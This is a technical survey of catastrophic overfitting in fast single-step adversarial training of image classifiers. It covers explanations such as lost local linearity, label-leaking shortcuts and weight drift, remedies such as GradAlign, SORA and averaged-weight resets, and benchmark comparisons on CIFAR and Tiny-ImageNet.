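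N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in *Make Some Noise* (2022), returns to random starts and needs no storage. It adds noise from a wide range, typically −2ε to 2ε on CIFAR-10, takes an FGSM step of size ε, and skips the final clipping to the ε-ball. A coordinate of the training image can therefore move by up to 3ε, although the threat model allows only ε. Without clipping, the gradient step shifts each coordinate by the full ε on average, whereas clipping reduces the average shift to 0.75ε for a random start with the same step size. De Jorge and colleagues reported that models trained this way stayed robust at radii where the clipped version collapsed. Both versions use two passes per update.

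## Catastrophic overfitting: why single-step training can collapse

Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting but did not explain it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then the two attacks had been almost equally strong, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM.

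In catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to the single-step attack used in training. The name is misleading because it suggests a failure to generalise from training images to new ones. Wong and colleagues' stopping rule detects the collapse by running PGD on a training minibatch, so robustness disappears on training images too. The robust risk and the empirical robust risk rise together, and the error that grows is the gap between the loss the single-step attack reaches and the worst-case loss.

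A random start raises the radius at which FGSM training collapses but does not prevent the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, it raised the largest radius at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Free training and PGD-2 training also collapsed, though at larger radii than plain FGSM. Early stopping preserves only part of the robustness. At 16/255, FGSM with a random start and early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

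Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints every 25 batches and found that the steep fall in robustness took about 75 batches. Of the images that the network had classified robustly, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. The network had classified most of these with a small margin all along. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on them in a partly similar order.

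### Loss of local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to a change in the shape of the loss around each image. They start from the fact that FGSM is exact where the input gradient is constant, and add three steps:

1. Early in training the gradient is nearly constant, so training on FGSM examples produces real robustness.
2. Later, the weights can reach values at which the gradient varies strongly inside the ball, and FGSM starts to miss the damaging points.
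3. Training on the harmless points it finds instead does little to restore robustness, so the network stays vulnerable.

To test steps 1 and 2, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment, which compares the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point in the ball around it:

E [ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ], with η ~ Uniform(−ε, ε) in each coordinate

The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear inside the ball and close to 0 if neighbouring gradients are nearly orthogonal. In their network it started at 0.85 and rose to 0.95, then dropped to 0.05 in the epoch in which robustness vanished. They also proved that a very wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, which helps explain why FGSM training starts well.

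Step 3 has exceptions. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) observed that training with a random start sometimes collapses and then recovers, and they argue that the random start helps by making this recovery possible. To test this, they removed the random start and ran a few batches of PGD training whenever a collapse began, and training still recovered. They expect recovery to become less likely late in training, when the learning rate is small.

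The argument does not explain why training leaves the linear region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a clue in a one-layer convolutional network with only four filters, which collapsed in the same way as the large one when trained at ε = 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Tiny changes to the image then switched many of the network's units on or off, and each switch changed the gradient. Setting this one filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

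### The length of the perturbation

If the loss is curved, a linear approximation gets worse with distance. Write g for the input gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives. For a smooth loss,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

FGSM ignores the last term, which grows with the square of the length of δ. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore suspected that a random start helps simply by making perturbations shorter. They proved that for an input with d coordinates and a step size α between 0 and 2ε,

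E ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

For the step of α = 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommend, the terms under the second root add up to (0.333 + 0.781 − 0.326)ε² = 0.789ε². The root is 0.888ε, or about 7.1/255 per coordinate when ε = 8/255. With α = 2ε, the bound is ε, the same as for plain FGSM. This fits the earlier results, in which training with a step of 2ε collapsed despite the random start.

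If length is what matters, a plain FGSM step of 7/255 should do about as well as a random start, and it did. With early stopping in every run, the 7/255 step gave 45.35% robust accuracy and the random start gave 45.60%, while a plain 8/255 step gave 36.35%. Because the runs stopped early, these figures compare the best robustness each method reached and do not show that a 7/255 step never collapses.

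Another experiment tested the suggestion that training examples must cover the inside of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD-10 training but moved every finished perturbation to a corner of the ball, so that each coordinate was −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD-10 training. Covering the interior is therefore unnecessary, at least when training uses several gradient steps to find the corner.

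Perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation, however, because N-FGSM uses longer perturbations and is more stable. Its noise, drawn from −2ε to 2ε, has a mean square of 4ε²/3 per coordinate, and its gradient step adds about ε². The root-mean-square perturbation is therefore roughly 1.53ε per coordinate, or about 12/255 at ε = 8/255. The gradient step is as long as in plain FGSM, so the linear approximation has to hold over the same distance, and the wide noise must help in some other way.

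ImageNet is another exception. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that at ε = 6/255, training with a random start failed after three epochs, while training with plain FGSM did not. They did not repeat these runs with several random seeds, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Remedies that make the network smoother

Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose GradAlign, which directly rewards gradient alignment by adding a multiple of 1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) to the training loss. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, FGSM with GradAlign did not collapse even at ε = 32/255, or in a 200-epoch run at a smaller radius. Longer training did slowly reduce the model's robustness on test images, so GradAlign prevents catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

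The penalty is slow to compute because its gradient with respect to the weights requires differentiating through another gradient. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that this makes FGSM training about three times slower. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) measured 3.02 hours for GradAlign and 2.34 hours for PGD-10 training on the same GPU, although a threefold slowdown should still leave GradAlign faster than PGD-10. At the measured speed, GradAlign is useful mainly as evidence about the cause of catastrophic overfitting.

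That evidence has also become weaker. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report that GradAlign collapsed in all three of their CIFAR-10 runs at 16/255, with a final accuracy of 0% under PGD-10. A different training schedule or penalty weight may explain the disagreement. Measuring gradient alignment in those runs would settle whether the penalty was too weak to keep the gradients aligned, which would leave the linearity argument intact, or the network collapsed despite high alignment, which would refute it.

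ELLE, from *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), enforces linearity with less computation. It compares loss values at several points in the ball and penalises departures from a straight line, which avoids differentiating a gradient. You and Lee measured 0.97 hours for ELLE, close to the 0.86 hours for FGSM with a random start. But ELLE is not fully reliable. In the CIFAR-10 results that Pan tabulates, its accuracy under AutoAttack has a standard deviation of 25 points across seeds, which suggests that at least one run failed.

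Another penalty targets the examples on which the attack fails. If the loss were linear, a step along the sign of its gradient would always raise it. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls an example abnormal if the attack fails to mislead the network and has the opposite of its intended effect, typically lowering the loss. Lin describes a feedback loop in which training on abnormal examples further distorts the decision boundary, which creates more of them. AAER, which Lin developed with colleagues, adds a regulariser that suppresses abnormal examples.

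Abnormal examples are probably a symptom of collapse at first. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that gradient alignment began to fall before the share of abnormal examples changed in one FGSM run. The feedback loop could still speed up a collapse once it has begun. On PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images, AAER did not prevent failure, and its model reached only 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack.

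You and Lee change the training loss and leave the attack as it is. Write z for the network's logits on the clean image, z′ for its logits on the perturbed one, p for the predicted probabilities on the clean image, and e for the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature is at most ½. This gives a quadratic upper bound on the loss under attack:

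L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·(p − e) + ¼ ‖z′ − z‖²

In a two-class example where the first class is correct, clean logits of (2, 0) and perturbed logits of (0, 1) give a true loss of 1.31 and a bound of 1.73. Minimising the bound lowers the clean loss and discourages large changes in the logits between the two images, which makes the network smoother.

The bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, not to any worse one. This may be why the method's effect depends on the attack. It raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign, but lowered it from 43.34% to 38.48% for FGSM with a random start. You and Lee suggest that in this last case the method smoothed the network around misleading perturbations. Clean accuracy in that run also fell, from 84.32% to 71.13%, which is close to what Wong and colleagues found when they stopped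 training just before a collapse. Since You and Lee keep the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, the new loss may instead have made the collapse happen earlier.

### Overfitting to one step size

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, against FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network resists the attack only at certain step sizes.

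A simple curve shows how this can happen. Suppose the attack moves a distance t along the sign of the gradient, in pixel levels, and changes the loss by at − bt². The loss increases most at t = a/(2b), and beyond t = a/b the attack lowers it below its starting value. With a = 1 and b = 0.15, the loss peaks at t = 3.33, where it has risen by 1.67. A full step of 8 changes it by 8 − 9.6 = −1.6, so the perturbed image is easier for the network than the original. FGSM trains only on this easier image, so its training loss does not penalise the peak. PGD with steps of 2 moves to t = 2 and then t = 4, where the loss is 1.6 higher than at the start. The slope is negative there, so the next step goes back towards the peak.

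The slopes at the two ends of a step are enough to locate the peak of such a curve. If a step of size α starts with slope s and ends with slope s′, the best step is

α* = α / (1 − s′/s)

In the example, s = 1 and s′ = 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so α* = 8/2.4 = 3.33, which is correct. Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, applies this to a network. The attack already computes the input gradient g at the start of the step. The gradient g′ at the end comes from the backward pass for the weight update, as in Free training. With p = sign(g), the ratio s′/s becomes p·g′/‖g‖₁.

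SORA keeps a moving average v of this ratio over past minibatches and sets the maximum step size for the next minibatch to 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 2ε. It starts from a random point and draws each coordinate's step size at random between zero and that maximum. At ε = 8/255, the cap applies when v is above about 0.68.

PertAlign, the cosine between the same two gradients, g and g′, provides a warning signal. It needs almost no extra computation, unlike gradient alignment, which requires a gradient at an additional point. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Pan found that a related measure, the cosine between the training attack's direction and that of PGD, also declined over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. A training algorithm could therefore respond before the collapse, although checks made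 once per epoch would usually miss the signal.

How much the adaptive step size contributes to SORA's stability depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step almost throughout, so the adaptive rule hardly affected training, and its stability there must come mostly from the noise and varied steps. On PathMNIST, the rule changed the step repeatedly, and removing it cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random choice of step for each coordinate only lowered accuracy to 45.35%. Teymourian and colleagues argue that too little variety in the perturbations causes the collapse, but in their PathMNIST ablation, the size of the step mattered much more.

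### Shortcuts in the perturbation

A collapsed network can be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracies of 39.40% on clean images, 47.41% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. An attack can improve accuracy in this way only if the perturbation carries information about the correct label.

That information comes from the attack, because FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient. For a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1, the perturbation is −ε·y·sign(w), so all images of one class receive the same pattern and all images of the other receive its negative. A linear classifier cannot benefit from this, but a network with some units that detect the pattern could classify from it alone. The shortcut also works on attacked test images, since FGSM uses their true labels too. PGD prevents this shortcut by recomputing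 the gradient, which changes the perturbation once the pattern no longer raises the loss.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, ask why a network would depend on such a shortcut. Features that survive an attack are hard to learn, and a collapse might let the network keep using easier, fragile ones. Nobody can cleanly separate robust from fragile features in real photographs, so the researchers added their own feature, a pattern β·v(y), to each image x with label y. The pattern was easy to learn and the same for every image of a class. FGSM training then collapsed at smaller values of ε than it does on the original images.

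The researchers changed the data and kept the training method the same, so this is good causal evidence that an easy feature can trigger a collapse. It does not show that such features trigger the collapse on unmodified CIFAR-10.

In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute the collapse mainly to a shortcut they call self-fitting, in which the network embeds information in the perturbation and classifies from that instead of from the image. They also show that the collapse can occur in multi-step training, so the shortcut does not depend on using a single gradient step. Lin similarly describes pseudo-robust shortcuts that let a network bypass genuine robustness, and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training, by amounts that vary across layers.

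### The comparison with backdoors

Zhao and colleagues compare the shortcut to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network later assigns any image containing it to a chosen class. On this view, the FGSM perturbations of a collapsed network contain a weak trigger for each correct class. To test this, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that penalises features shared within a class. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-10 without the term and 33.99% with it.

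Some of Zhao and colleagues' other measurements fit the idea less well. If perturbations carried a strong class label after the collapse, those for different classes should look more distinct, but they differed by class in a stable network at epoch 5 and overlapped in the collapsed network at epoch 20. Zhao and colleagues explain the overlap by saying that a separate pathway dominates the gradient and that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. This is possible, but it makes it harder to test for the trigger by looking at the perturbations alone.

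The comparison also led to two remedies. Fine-tuning on clean images for one epoch, a standard way to remove backdoors, brought collapsed networks out of the failed state, but the collapse tended to return once adversarial training resumed. The second remedy acts on the weights. Zhao and colleagues noticed that collapsed networks contain a few weights far larger than the rest of their layer. For each weight w in a convolutional layer whose average absolute weight is w̄, they add the penalty

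exp( |w − w̄| / w̄ − 10 ) · |w − w̄|

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight deviates by w̄, the exponential factor is about 0.0001, so the penalty hardly affects it. At ten times w̄ the factor is 1, and at twelve times it is 7.4. With this penalty, all three runs at ε = 16/255 stayed stable in a setting where FGSM with a random start had collapsed every time. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent the collapse, and clipping large weights worked only some of the time.

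Zhao and colleagues then tried the penalty on a related problem without adversarial training. They trained networks on images with a pattern deliberately added for each class, which normally prevents a network from learning anything useful about clean images. With patterns of size 4/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71%. With patterns of size 8/255, clean accuracy reached only 46.57% with the penalty. Zhao and colleagues report that networks can learn large patterns without unusually large weights, so outlying weights are not necessary for every shortcut.

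### Drift in the weights

Pan's preprint tracks the weights during the collapse. Pan trained a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and saved both the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the first collapsed one, the PGD-10 accuracy of the current weights fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The PGD-10 accuracy of the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%.

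The running average is stable partly because it keeps 99.95% of its old value at each batch. After 100 batches, the new weights make up only about 5% of it, so it cannot follow a sudden change. Its stability over longer periods is more informative. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from a public benchmark, the average also collapsed in four, between 6 and 24 epochs later, and survived to the end in the other seven. It eventually collapsed in all nine CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could check.

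To compare the two versions, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights θ̄ to the current weights θ:

θ(s) = θ̄ + s · (θ − θ̄), with s from 0 to 1

At each point, Pan reran the attack and measured the training objective and PGD-10 accuracy. Across 12 pairs of checkpoints, the objective stayed within ±7.5% of its level along each path. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along the same kind of path. Pan concludes that training does almost nothing to resist this movement, so noise in the updates can carry the weights out of the robust region.

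This seems hard to reconcile with the jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded. If the network classifies twice as many attacked images correctly, its loss under that attack should fall considerably. FGSM accuracy rose in Pan's runs too. Label smoothing could explain why the objective barely moved. Pan's protocol uses a smoothing value of 0.4. In the usual form of label smoothing, this lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.64 and gives each of the other nine classes 0.04. The table shows the effect for a network that spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes.

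| Probability of the correct class | Ordinary cross-entropy | With smoothing of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.62 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.69 |

Raising the correct class's probability from 0.35 to 0.55 would turn many errors into correct answers. It lowers the ordinary loss by 43% but the smoothed loss by only 10%, which fits inside a band of ±7.5%. At 0.90 the smoothed loss is higher than at 0.35, because smoothing penalises confidence. FGSM accuracy can therefore rise sharply while the objective hardly changes. Pan does not compare paths with and without smoothing, so it is unknown whether this is what happened. The two studies also compare different things, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed the current weights from one epoch to the next, while Pan's path begins at the average.

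A flat objective also doesn't prove that training isn't pushing the weights. A weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, but Pan recomputed it at every point on the path. The measured change in the objective therefore combines the effects of changing the weights and changing the perturbations. These effects could cancel if each update lowers the loss on the current perturbations and the next attack's perturbations raise it again.

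Pan's results for plain FGSM point to such a force. Averaging the weights cancels random movement, but here the average eventually drifted along with the weights, which Pan attributes to a persistent bias in the drift. Noise on a flat loss surface would not produce this bias. One possible source is a shortcut that lowers the loss on attacked images.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with their running average once robustness starts to fall. The method measures PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after each epoch and resets the weights to the average if accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, with no more than five per run.

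The threshold has to be set precisely. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of a collapse it fell at least 9.6 points below. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of ten, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

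With plain FGSM, the reset reached 38.34%, no better than using the averaged weights without resets. Pan therefore combines it with a training loss that keeps the logits on clean and attacked images close together. This combination did not collapse in any of four CIFAR-10 runs, but a reset occurred in only one of them. Two of the four seeds had collapsed without the reset mechanism, so one of those two avoided collapse in the second set of runs even though no reset occurred. Pan notes that small changes to the code can alter which seeds collapse. The best evidence for the reset is the one run in which it occurred, together with a control that reset the same seed at a fixed epoch and reached 49.99%.

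### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Most of these explanations can be true together. Lost linearity, abnormal examples and epsilon overfitting all describe how the loss changes around an image. The shortcut accounts suggest why training would produce that change, and weight drift describes how the weights move as it develops. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the collapse to an imbalance between the inner and outer optimisation. This is general enough to cover all of them, since in each case the attack has become too weak for the network it is meant to train.

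The two explanations do conflict on whether the training objective rewards the collapse. The network's loss on FGSM examples should fall if it has found a useful shortcut, but stay about the same if the weights have drifted across a flat region. Repeating Pan's measurements without label smoothing, and with perturbations held fixed along the path, would distinguish the two.

Researchers also disagree about where the damage lies in the network. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a few outlying weights are responsible for most of the shortcut. Pan restored the most changed parts of a collapsed network to their earlier values, but PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the 40.9% of a healthy network, which suggests that the damage is widespread. However, Pan restored whole blocks of weights, so outliers scattered through many layers could have remained. Nobody has yet tested the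 two claims directly against each other.

The evidence is firmest on how the attack fails. The gradient at the starting point stops indicating where the damaging perturbations are, and this begins before robustness falls. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Pan, and Teymourian and colleagues each measured this in a different way. Researchers have not settled what pushes the weights into that state, and no remedy has worked in every setting. Single-step training therefore still needs regular PGD checks, with enough steps to be reliable. In Pan's collapsed networks, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 still broke the model.

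## Fast methods compared under equal conditions, and savings outside the attack

The same fast method can score very differently from one experiment to the next. In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained FGSM with a random start on CIFAR-10. Its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% after 110 epochs and 42.92% after a shorter cyclic schedule.

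Reported training times differ as much between studies. Jia and colleagues timed Free training at 215 minutes and random-start FGSM at 51, a ratio of 4.2. Pan and Yao (2026) measured a ratio of 1.04 in *FastAT Benchmark*. The two groups probably counted epochs differently. With eight replays, Free training makes eight passes over each minibatch, four times as many as FGSM, so it should take about four times as long unless it runs for fewer epochs.

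The network architecture also varies between evaluations. The original code for NuAT, a single-step method, adds a ReLU layer to each block, while Jia and colleagues tested it without those layers. Some entries on public leaderboards also train on hundreds of millions of generated images, which makes it hard to tell how much a new attack contributed.

### The FastAT Benchmark

To remove these differences, Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods, including PGD training, in one codebase. They used the same 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 images. Every run lasted 100 epochs and used the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation, with no extra data. They repeated each run with three random seeds and recorded accuracy, GPU time and peak memory. Pan and Yao helped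 develop four of the methods they compared, including LIET, but they have released their code and results for others to check.

The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. Its last row comes from Pan's later paper on resetting to the averaged weights, which follows the same protocol with four seeds.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
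| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.39 |
| PGD without averaging | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 1.30 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 1.90 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 2.01 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 1.39 |
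| Averaged-weight reset | 79.68% | 50.45% ± 0.20 | about 3,780 | not reported |

NuAT and LIET came closest to PGD with averaging, and trained 2.4 and 2.7 times faster. N-FGSM was 3.6 times faster but lost 2.7 points. These savings are much smaller than the factors of several hundred in earlier papers, because here PGD training also uses the small network and the modern schedule. The fastest method was FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of random-start FGSM designed for smoother convergence, which reached 48.64% in 1,824 seconds. However, small differences in time mean little, since plain FGSM took 1,996 seconds, about 5% longer than FGSM with a random start, although it does slightly less work.

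NuAT adds a penalty computed over a whole minibatch. The method subtracts the network's outputs on the clean images from those on the perturbed ones and puts the differences in a matrix with one row per image. The penalty is the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. If the outputs for two images both shift by (1, 0), the norm is √2, or about 1.41. If they shift by (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 2. For shifts of a given size, the penalty is therefore larger when they point in different directions. Pan describes the opposite, a penalty on shifts concentrated in a few directions. LIET removes label information during training, which should weaken the shortcut through the perturbation described in the previous section.

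The order changes on the harder datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.90% ± 0.17 | 19.77% ± 0.16 | 28,573 |
| PGD without averaging | 21.44% ± 0.23 | 17.04% ± 0.08 | 28,575 |
| NuAT | 14.41% ± 3.29 | 10.20% ± 0.44 | 15,309 |
| LIET | 26.64% ± 0.13 | 19.88% ± 0.09 | 11,463 |
| GradAlign | 25.37% ± 0.14 | 17.87% ± 0.19 | 35,944 |
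| N-FGSM | 24.86% ± 0.46 | 18.79% ± 0.08 | 8,163 |
| FGSM with random start | 21.42% ± 2.24 | 16.33% ± 0.67 | 8,129 |
| Averaged-weight reset | 27.15% ± 0.04 | 20.47% ± 0.11 | not reported |

On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD with averaging and was less robust. FGSM-PGI, which stores perturbations between epochs, reached 19.55%, nearly matching LIET, but needed 18.57 GB of memory against LIET's 4.61 GB.

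NuAT did much worse on both of these datasets. Pan's experiments suggest that the weight on NuAT's nuclear-norm term may have been badly tuned for them, which can happen even when a benchmark gives every method the same schedule. Pan's training loss also contains the nuclear norm. With the weight of 4 that worked on CIFAR-10, Pan's method reached only 11.2% on CIFAR-100, and lowering the weight to 1 raised this to about 26%.

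Uneven tuning may also explain part of the averaged-weight reset's lead of about half a point over LIET. Pan chose the method's penalty weights separately for each dataset, using sweeps scored with AutoAttack, but took the other methods' results unchanged from the benchmark. The reset never occurred in the reported runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so those scores come from the training loss alone. Pan also notes that four CIFAR-10 runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

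### Do single-step methods match PGD?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. On CIFAR-10, 14 of the benchmark's 18 single-step methods beat PGD without weight averaging (44.33%), but none reached PGD with averaging (50.49%). LIET can fairly be said to match PGD on all three datasets. It came out 0.11 points ahead on Tiny-ImageNet, which is within the variation between seeds, and 0.26 points behind on CIFAR-100.

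The PGD run without averaging also seems inconsistent with the benchmark's protocol. Pan and Yao say that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method, yet they list PGD with and without averaging as separate entries, 6.2 points apart on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM, random-start FGSM and N-FGSM all used 1.39 GB of memory on CIFAR-10, the same as PGD with averaging, while PGD without it used 1.30 GB. The corresponding figures on Tiny-ImageNet were 4.56 GB and 4.47 GB. The fast methods therefore seem to have kept an averaged copy of the weights, and the PGD entry without averaging is probably the only exception. If so, the fast methods are fairly compared with PGD with averaging.

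Jia and colleagues' earlier comparison has a similar imbalance. Their method, FGSM-LAW, reached 49.22% accuracy under AutoAttack in 81 minutes, and PGD training reached 48.93% in 265 minutes. But FGSM-LAW includes weight averaging and Cutout, an augmentation that masks part of each training image, and the PGD run had neither. Without them, FGSM-LAW reached 48.05%. In the same comparison, FGSM-PGI reached 49.00% without averaging, so a single-step method can match PGD training when neither uses averaging, at least in single runs on CIFAR-10.

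Ordinary weight averaging did not help random-start FGSM in this study, because the average collapsed along with the current weights. Jia and colleagues then left an update out of the average whenever accuracy on the attacked minibatch came too close to clean accuracy, a sign that the attack had failed. This raised the final AutoAttack accuracy from 0% to 46.53%.

### What checkpoint selection hides

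Pan and Yao test the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out validation images. If a network collapses at epoch 20, their tables show how robust it was beforehand but not the collapse. The 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs that Pan studied come from this benchmark's released training curves. Pan counted a run as collapsed if its PGD-10 accuracy fell by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stayed below 10% for the next three epochs, while its FGSM accuracy remained above 30%.

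A method's score can depend heavily on which weights are evaluated. The benchmark lists plain FGSM at 37.28% ± 0.30, although the current weights collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three of Pan's reruns. Pan attributes the benchmark score to the averaged weights, which had not yet collapsed. Jia and colleagues instead report final checkpoints, where random-start FGSM scored 0.00% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

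Choosing a checkpoint this way is legitimate, since anyone training a model can do the same. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images takes about a tenth of the computation of one FGSM epoch. But a run that collapses early is left with an undertrained network, which may explain some of the 5.33-point spread for random-start FGSM.

Selecting checkpoints by their accuracy under PGD-10 can also pick one that has already failed. ELLE, which penalises departures from a straight line, averaged 50.74% accuracy under PGD-10 on the CIFAR-10 test images but 32.46% ± 25.27 under AutoAttack. That average and spread fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%, so one run probably failed completely without its PGD-10 accuracy showing it. Pan describes a similar checkpoint with 43.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 and 7.5% under AutoAttack. The direction of its training attack had almost nothing in common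 with PGD's, so comparing the two directions would have revealed the failure.

That check failed for another collapsed network. Its directions still agreed and its validation accuracy under PGD-10 was 59.2%, but its test accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation images. This is doubtful because training did not use those images and the accuracies were measured under attacks of different strengths. Gradient masking that defeats a ten-step attack but not a fifty-step one could produce the same gap. Running PGD-50 on the validation images would help distinguish these explanations.

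### Shorter schedules and a late switch

A shorter schedule saves time with any attack. Jia and colleagues cut multi-step PGD training from 265 to 78 minutes by using fewer epochs and a cyclic learning rate, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.93% to 46.83%. FGSM-PGI, which uses a single-step attack, took 73 minutes on the long schedule and reached 49.00%, 2.2 points more than PGD on the short schedule.

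Training can also begin without an attack. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained on clean images first and switched to PGD-20 for the rest of a 100-epoch run. If ordinary training takes up a share f of the epochs, and an ordinary epoch lasts t₀ and an adversarial one t₁, the share of time saved is

f · (1 − t₀/t₁)

On their hardware, t₀ was 19.25 seconds and t₁ was 123.85 seconds. Ten ordinary epochs saved 8.45% of the training time, 20 saved 16.89% and 30 saved 25.34%. The saving cannot exceed f, and it shrinks when the attack is fast. With single-step training, where t₀ is about half of t₁, 20 ordinary epochs would save only 10%.

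Robustness held up as long as the ordinary phase was short:

| Ordinary epochs out of 100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.50% | 40.13% |
| 10 | 68.41% | 40.42% |
| 20 | 68.41% | 40.17% |
| 30 | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40 | 67.14% | 39.11% |
| 50 | 64.02% | 36.80% |
| 60 | 62.10% | 35.06% |

On CIFAR-10, 20 ordinary epochs left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged (36.21% against 36.23%) and raised clean accuracy from 70.16% to 72.97%. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy fell slightly, from 16.63% to 16.23%. But Wang and colleagues' baseline is weak. Their PGD models are about eight points less robust than Pan and Yao's PGD run without averaging, and 14 points less robust than the run with it. It is still unclear whether a late switch is equally harmless to a well-tuned model.

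Wang and colleagues also bound the robust risk of the final model by the average risk over all stages of training, plus terms for sampling error and for how much the training distribution shifts between stages. The first step of the argument fails if the final stage is harder than the average one, which is likely here because the ordinary epochs use clean images, on which the risk is low. The experiments support the method better than this bound does.

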